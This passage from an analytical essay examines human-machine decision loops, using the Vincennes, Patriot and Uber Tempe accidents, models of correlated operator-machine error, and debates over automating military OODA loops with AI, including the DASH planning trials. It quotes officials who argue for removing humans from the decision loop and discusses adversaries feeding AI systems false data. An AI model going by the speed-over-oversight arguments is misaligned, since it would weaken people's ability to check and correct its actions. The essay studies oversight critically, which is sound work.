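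Uber could also have built its operators' experience into the software months before the crash. The operator and her colleagues told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks during tests, and their training covered such encounters. Uber therefore knew enough to prepare its operators for an event that its software did not account for.

### What each model would have brought up

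The table below applies four of the approaches discussed so far to these accidents. Each entry is a question that an analyst using that approach would probably have asked.

| Approach | Vincennes | Patriot | Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loop, with a level of automation for each stage | Does the person who interprets a track see its altitude? | Can the crew judge a classification well enough to override it? | Who brakes while the system suppresses its own braking? |
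| Paired loops | What if the adviser doesn't look at the altitude on his console? | Do wrong classifications follow a pattern, such as descending aircraft that don't reply? | Does the classification change although the object stays the same? |
| Team-level accounts | Who else has assessed this aircraft, and can they reach the captain? | Who knows which friendly aircraft are returning? | What did the car lose when Uber removed the second operator? |
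| STPA | What feedback would correct a false belief that the aircraft is descending? | What else could explain the missing reply? | What if the operator and the system each leave braking to the other? |

The single loop is more useful for analysing the Tempe crash than its critics might expect. A designer who had to name an owner for every stage would have found one second in which the system would not brake and nobody had warned the person responsible for braking. The loop is least useful for the Patriot accident, because the computer's classification and the crew's belief would go into the same orientation box. In the official account, the junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado. This is accurate, but it also treats the crew and the computer as one agent and leaves out whether the crew had formed their own view.

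The Tempe crash is the easiest case for a paired-loop diagram. The method's standard questions about variability and stability lead directly to the system's changing classification, and an analyst who drew the exchanges would see that no arrow reached the operator when the system began to suppress braking. A diagram of the Vincennes case with one lane for the crew and one for Aegis would miss the most important exchange, the false report of a descent, because it passed between people in the same lane. The analyst would need separate lanes for the petty officer, the adviser, the captain and Sides.

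Team-level accounts lead analysts more quickly to people outside the immediate team. The battalion headquarters and the crew of Sides both had information that could have helped, and an analyst mapping who knew what would have looked for a link to them. In Tempe, the same approach draws attention to Uber's decision in autumn 2017 to give one operator the duties of two. The second operator's main job had been to record unusual events on a laptop, so it is uncertain whether a second operator would have seen the woman in time. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and added watching the road to that person's duties.

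STPA is particularly useful for the Patriot accident because the crew acted on a false belief. It would also cover the Tornado's crew, who thought their identification equipment was working. For the Vincennes, it leads to a remedy the Chairman recommended, which was to look into showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

All of these answers benefit from hindsight. Anyone who has read the investigations knows that altitude mattered on Vincennes and that the bicycle mattered in Tempe, and can easily write a question about either. An analyst working beforehand would have had hundreds of equally reasonable questions to choose from. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode, so the record would have looked reassuring.

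Earlier accidents can also mislead an analyst. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate USS Stark by mistake. The Navy then gave its captains clearer authority to defend themselves before anyone fired at them, and the investigation of Flight 655 lists the memory of Stark among the influences on the captain of USS Vincennes. A designer who had studied only the Stark attack would have tried to make ships respond sooner.

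With these reservations, the accidents show what a loop model can and cannot distinguish. If an analyst writes the contents of each orientation into a paired-loop diagram, conflicting assessments appear as different entries, and a missing assessment appears as an empty box. But unless the analyst knows where each entry came from, a copied assessment looks like an independent one, as it did with the runway assistant.

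### The arithmetic of correlated error

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are an illustration and don't describe any of the three accidents. Suppose that a person and a machine answer the same yes/no question, and that each is wrong 10% of the time. With probability *c*, the person adopts the machine's answer without checking it. Otherwise, the person works out an answer independently. The probability that both are wrong is then:

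0.1*c* + 0.01(1 − *c*)

The first part covers copied answers, which are wrong whenever the machine's answer is wrong. The second covers independent answers, where both are wrong only 10% of 10% of the time. If the person never copies, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the person copies 80% of the time, both are wrong in 8.2%. For 1,000 decisions, the results are as follows:

| Outcome | Never copies (*c* = 0) | Usually copies (*c* = 0.8) |
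|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 882 |
| They disagree | 180 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 82 |

The person is wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases in each column, so testing the person and the machine separately would not reveal the difference between the columns. Agreement, usually a sign of good teamwork, would be misleading too. It rises from 82% to more than 96% when the person usually copies the machine, but the share of agreements that are wrong also rises, from about 1.2% to 8.5%. The machine is wrong in 100 cases in each column. An independent person gets 90 of those cases right, while one who usually copies the machine gets only 18 right.

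The loop diagram is the same in both columns, with an arrow showing the machine's answer going to the person. An engineer who treated the two orientation boxes as independent checks would expect both to be wrong in 1% of cases, and that estimate would be off by a factor of eight.

A person's and a machine's errors can be correlated even when neither copies the other. Suppose that a tenth of all cases are hard, and that the person and the machine are each wrong in 55% of those and in 5% of the rest. Each is wrong 10% of the time overall. If they work independently on every case, both are wrong in about 3.3% of cases, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were uncorrelated, because the same cases are hard for both. The missing reply from the Tornado similarly pointed both the computer and the crew towards the same mistake.

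Copying between people has the same effect. On Vincennes, four people came to believe the aircraft was descending. If each had read the altitude separately and had a 10% chance of getting it wrong, all four would have been wrong only once in 10,000 times, and the captain would have had very good reason to believe them. But if three of them were repeating what they had heard on the ship's voice circuit, their reports added little evidence to the first.

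### Attaching probabilities to the diagram

A loop modeller can reply that a diagram is meant to show structure, and that an engineer can add probabilities to it, such as the machine's error rate beside its orient step and the value of *c* beside the arrow to the human. Models that combine interacting OODA loops with Bayesian networks already provide a mathematical framework for this. This is a good answer to the complaint that the two columns have the same diagram, because the labels on the arrow would differ.

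An accident shows that people can rely too much on a machine, but not how often they do. The Patriot inquiry describes crews trained to trust their system but doesn't report how many wrong classifications they accepted or rejected. Uber identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It usually checked the videos only after someone had reported a possible violation, so this number is a poor measure of how many operators had stopped watching the road. The operator in Tempe looked down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. This figure does measure inattention, but only for one person on one evening.

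To estimate *c* for a particular task, researchers would need to record four things for each decision:

- the person's answer before seeing the machine's
- the machine's answer
- the person's final answer
- the correct answer, established separately

The most informative cases are those where the person was right at first and the machine was wrong. In the simple model, *c* is the proportion of these cases in which the person switches to the machine's answer. When the person and the machine are each wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 decisions yield about 90 such cases, enough to estimate a *c* near 0.8 to within about eight percentage points. If the machine were wrong only once in 1,000 decisions, researchers would need about 100,000 decisions for the same precision.

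Asking for an answer first may also change the result, because people who have committed to a view may defend it. Researchers could instead plant wrong recommendations in a simulator and compare how often people make the same mistake with and without those recommendations. But participants who suspect a test will probably check more carefully than an operator at the end of a quiet shift. The value will also vary with workload, fatigue, experience and the time available, so one number on an arrow could be badly wrong for the situation that matters most.

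A designer may not need an exact value for *c*. If she knows only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the joint error rate in the illustration is between 2.8% and 8.2%. If even 2.8% is too high, she already has reason to add a check that doesn't depend on either partner.

Volvo had fitted the car in Tempe with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the speed of impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Uber has since changed its radar frequency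 and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority, so that both can run at once.

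## Whether a faster loop leaves time to compare assessments

Automatic brakes like Volvo's can act in a fraction of a second. A person needs at least a few seconds to compare their assessment with a machine's, and several minutes if the plan is complicated. Many military planners want the whole decision to take less time than this comparison, because they expect opponents to let machines decide. Critics answer that a faster decision doesn't help if the assessment behind it is wrong.

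### The case for speed

American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes a 2017 passage in which the retired Marine general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain describe a future "hyperwar", where human decisions are almost entirely absent from the OODA loop and each cycle is nearly instantaneous. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, said in December 2023, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." The Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* reports that he accepted that people could supervise an AI system, but thought they would lose if they tried to intervene.

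According to an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing but cannot shorten human deliberation in the same way, so a person at the decide step limits the speed of the whole cycle. An opponent who also automates that step will be orders of magnitude faster. The author makes this argument only for contests in which speed is decisive, and thinks human judgement adds real value in planning, logistics and intelligence analysis.

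The essay's main example is the defence of computer networks. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time from the disclosure of a software vulnerability to the first observed attack that exploits it. This time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. AI tools have begun to write fixes for the flaws they find, but a person usually reviews each fix before anyone installs it.

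These figures are stronger evidence about the near future than about the present. A ten-minute review takes less than 1% of a day and 17% of an hour, but it cannot fit into a minute. The average also refers to the first attack anywhere, so most networks will have somewhat longer.

In January, the US Department of War (2026) made "speed wins" a principle of its AI strategy and told its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Most of the strategy concerns how quickly the department buys and updates AI rather than how quickly a commander decides. Giordano and Annett (2026) address decision speed more directly in *The Evolution of the Loop*. They use "cognitive compression" for the shrinking interval between sensing and action, which makes it hard for a person to intervene meaningfully. They expect fast opponents to push armies towards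 delegating more, although somebody must remain accountable.

By July 2026 Kendall, now out of office, had attached a condition. According to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), he would let AI decide whom to kill once it did so better than a person, but "you got to be confident of that". That confidence has to come from testing the machine's judgements against people's on cases with known answers. Kendall's position therefore still requires comparison, but before the fighting.

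### Objections to speed as a goal

In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, written for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre in Germany, Daniels (2021) argued that the quality and timing of a decision matter as much as its speed. A force can run through its own loop so fast that it gets out of step with the adversary's. If a commander moves a unit three times before the enemy has noticed the first move, the second and third may achieve nothing. Daniels also cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND, in which machine speed led to quicker escalation and machines struggled to respond to signals of de-escalation. The result of a single wargame depends heavily on what its designers assumed about machines, but this one identified a risk that a measure of cycle time would miss.

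Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, objects to "rapid looping" because tactical decisions can have strategic effects that nobody had time to consider. He cites research showing that people defer to machines more readily under time pressure, so a faster loop is likely to increase over-reliance. He also cites Boyd's principle that the quick loops of lower levels must work within the slower rhythm of higher ones. A human-machine team could apply this principle by running the machine's fast loop inside limits that a person reviews more slowly.

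In mission command, senior officers state their intent and leave the details to subordinates. Johnson's account of it weakens the assumption that shared understanding always takes time. As Boyd also argued, people who already share an outlook can act on fewer orders, though they must first spend time together.

In *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, Raska (2025) worries mainly about automating orientation. In a fast engagement, operators may be unable to check the sources, logic or implications of a machine's decision. Raska calls the result a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability reinterpret the same events. An enemy could exploit this by feeding the systems false data. A defence expert he interviewed added that people point their sensors according to what they have already analysed, and analyse what they already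 believe they need to know. Speeding up such a loop would confirm an old assumption more often without testing it.

Raska concedes that fully AI-driven loops are still largely theoretical. He and Johnson argue mainly from how war and machine learning work in general, which gives good reason to expect trouble but doesn't show how often it would occur.

### From a loop to "predict-act"

The US Army War College's Sam White thinks the change is already under way. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, describes three stages by which the loop is becoming a straight line:

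1. **Recognise, decide, act.** Software merges sensor data into one picture, such as the one on an F-35 pilot's visor, and so combines observing with orienting.
2. **Anticipate, decide, act.** Software forecasts what an opponent may do, for example where it will set up defensive positions, and people prepare for several possibilities.
3. **Predict, act.** Software calculates a single outcome with a confidence score, and acts as soon as the score passes a preset threshold.

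In the last stage, a person only sets the conditions under which the machine will act. White's examples include the Phalanx gun and Iron Dome, which fire at incoming threats automatically, and Ukrainian drones that complete an attack by themselves when jamming cuts them off from their operators.

White warns that such a system can act on a prediction without understanding why it would come true. It may fail when an enemy does something absent from its training data. Two such systems could also trigger each other. By White's account, competing trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes during the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, before people could intervene. He fears that automated forces could escalate a crisis between nuclear powers in the same way.

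A reader of White's article objected that his first stage misrepresents Boyd. The reader argued that merging sensor data improves observation, whereas orientation includes noticing what is missing and being willing to abandon one's own view. In this view, the software bypasses orientation instead of speeding it up. The reader added that a confidence score reflects training data and assumptions from months or years earlier, so a high score does not show that the machine has understood the present situation.

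The straight line is somewhat exaggerated, since a gun that tracks a missile keeps correcting its aim from new radar data. But there is no longer a step at which a person could compare their assessment with the machine's before it fires.

### What DASH-3 measured

The most striking figures in favour of speed come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in simulated combat. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, describes the third experiment, DASH-3, held in Las Vegas. Six industry teams and one from the Air Force's innovation unit worked with American, Canadian and British operators.

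The task was to produce courses of action, sequences of moves that carry out a commander's intent. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026) dates the event to autumn 2025 and says the problems included planning airstrikes, rerouting aircraft after damage to a base, investigating unusual signals and defending a disabled ship.

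| | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | Under one minute | About 19 minutes |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 97% for the best software | 48%, described as typical |

The comparison is uneven because it sets the best software against typical human performance. Henley gives no average for the seven teams' tools and no result for the best human planners. She also doesn't say who judged the plans, what criteria they used or how many plans they assessed. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, called the software "up to 90% faster", although cutting the time from 19 minutes to under one saves about 95%.

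The result was less one-sided in an earlier round, DASH-2. Software made recommendations in under ten seconds but was only about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that Major General Robert Claude told a conference that the software had been roughly 400 times faster than people, but that not all of its plans were viable. The tools may have improved between the two rounds, but the tasks also changed.

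Even if the DASH-3 figures are accurate, they measure only how quickly software writes a plan and how often the plan is sound. They don't show whether an operator understood what a plan depended on, noticed unsound plans, or could have corrected the software. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point. The published times exclude the work of completing and checking such a plan, so they don't show how long the human-machine team needed.

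That work could take a long time. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent one minute on each of 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours. In practice, operators would look at only a few, and whatever ranks the solutions would determine which ones they see.

Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in DASH-3. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. A hurried operator is more likely to catch an absurd plan than a subtly wrong one, so the kind of error matters as well as the rate.

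### The arithmetic of an out-of-date view

A simple calculation shows why a faster machine does not by itself keep a person up to date. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the ship's officer takes 20 seconds from looking at the display to moving the helm, and that on a crowded fishing bank something relevant changes at random about once a minute. The probability that at least one change occurs within *t* seconds is:

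1 − e^(−*t*/60)

For 20 seconds this is about 28%, so in more than a quarter of cases the officer acts on a view that is already out of date. The result for other intervals is as follows:

| Seconds from observing to acting | View out of date |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 28% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 63% |

Now suppose that the display lags by five seconds, which raises the total to 25 seconds and the share to 34%. Replacing it with one that is fifty times faster brings the share down to just over 28%. Further improvements to the display achieve almost nothing, because the officer's own 20 seconds remain. Blaha's concurrent loops let human and machine each work at their own pace, which leaves the officer's delay in place when the machine gives no alert.

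The calculation supports advocates of speed on one point, that the human interval is the bottleneck. But it also shows two ways to deal with it, either taking the person out of the loop or telling the person when something has changed.

Suppose the system notices every change at once and tells the officer to start again, and she can still stop until two seconds before she acts. The share of her decisions based on out-of-date views falls from 28% to about 3%, while her average decision time rises from 20 to about 23 seconds because she sometimes has to start again. If changes come every ten seconds, however, she would restart so often that a decision would take more than 50 seconds on average, and 18% of her decisions would still be based on out-of-date views. The case for letting a machine act within preset limits is strongest in situations that change this quickly, such as a missile attack.

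Comparing assessments also takes time. If the officer spends another ten seconds comparing her view with the system's, and nothing interrupts her, the share of out-of-date views rises from 28% to 39%. The comparison is worthwhile only if it corrects enough errors to make up for this. Let *p* be the probability that her view is right when she forms it, and assume that any later change in the situation makes it wrong. The probability that her view is still right when she acts *t* seconds later is *p*·e^(−*t*/60). To make up for the ten extra seconds, the comparison has to multiply *p* by e^(10/60), or about 1.18.

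An officer who starts out right 70% of the time would therefore have to reach at least 83%. One who is already right more than 85% of the time could not gain from the comparison, because even being right every time would not make up for the delay. But if relevant changes came only every ten minutes, an improvement from 90% to 92% would be enough.

This treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they seldom are. Turning a ship unnecessarily wastes a few minutes, but shooting down an airliner kills hundreds of people. When an action is irreversible, comparing assessments can be worth the delay even if it results in fewer correct decisions overall. When an action is easy to undo, such as isolating a computer from a network, a machine can act first and a person can review the decision afterwards.

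The crew of USS Vincennes had about four minutes between the first report of a possible F-14 and the missile launch. That was long enough to check the aircraft's altitude, so more time alone might not have led anyone to check it.

### Interrupting on disagreement

Interrupting the officer for every change would soon become tiresome, so a designer could limit alerts to disagreements that affect the next action. The officer would enter that she expects the vessel ahead to stop and fish, and the system would alert her only if its own prediction called for a different course. White makes a related proposal for "circuit-breakers" and filters that warn commanders of possible deception, but he cites no trial of them.

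The system cannot detect a disagreement unless the person tells it what she thinks, which takes time. It may also raise false alarms, which Uber feared when it left out an emergency alert. Suppose that one case in 100 involves a dangerous disagreement, and that the alert sounds in 95% of these cases and in 5% of harmless ones. Only about one alert in six would then indicate a dangerous disagreement.

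Interruptions let the officer compare views without falling further behind events. If she takes 30 seconds, including ten for comparing views, and the system still makes her start again after each change, her average time rises to about 38 seconds, but the share of out-of-date views stays at 3%.

### Setting limits in advance

If there is no time to compare assessments during an engagement, people can decide beforehand what the machine may do. White wants commanders to require near-certainty before a system acts in an ambiguous crisis, and to accept less certainty in fast defensive fighting. He also wants the system's default response to uncertainty to be defensive or passive. For highly autonomous systems, INSS's *Losing the Loop* relies on validation before deployment and limits set in doctrine, while at a lower level of autonomy it recommends planned intervention points and enforced review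 cycles.

Limits set in advance take no time during the engagement, but whoever sets them has to judge a situation that hasn't happened yet. The Patriot battery's overly broad criteria were limits of this kind. A confidence threshold might not have helped, because a system can be confident and wrong, and a passive default is dangerous when the threat is real.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) uses fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to examine how people oversee AI agents that can act quickly across many systems. It distinguishes setting the agent's task and permissions beforehand, monitoring it as it works, and reconstructing afterwards what it did. It finds each practice necessary but limited. A laboratory has no enemy trying to deceive the agent, so limits on an agent that prove insufficient there would probably be insufficient in war.

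### Reserving time for comparison

White also recommends random audits in which staff reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. The audits would keep staff in practice and might expose a recurring error, but they come too late to correct the decision being examined. The reader who criticised his account of Boyd would add deliberate pauses before action, varying in length with the level of command and the possible consequences. During a pause, staff would ask whether a label is a fact or a probability, and which piece of evidence would most change their assessment.

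The Cipher Brief's essay raises a dilemma for any such review. There is little point in using the machine if a reviewer redoes its work, and little point in having a reviewer who doesn't. But a reviewer can check just the assumptions on which the plan depends. For a plan to move aircraft to another base, these might be that the runway is open, there is enough fuel and the enemy cannot reach the base. Checking these three assumptions takes less time than writing a plan, though somebody has to identify the right ones first.

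Planning tasks like those of DASH-3 should leave time to compare assessments. If software produces a plan in one minute and people spend five comparing its assumptions with their own, the total is less than a third of the 19 minutes that people needed alone. An opponent who skips the comparison would be five minutes ahead, which may be decisive against a missile but matters less when the aircraft take an hour to move.

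The Air Force could test how much the five minutes help. In DASH-3, staff introduced airfield closures by hand because the simulation could not fully represent the weather. In a later round, they could tell only the operators about one closure and enter another only into the software. Some teams would have one minute to review each plan and others five. The experimenters would record how many closures each team found, and whether both the operators and the software had accounted for them before the aircraft left.
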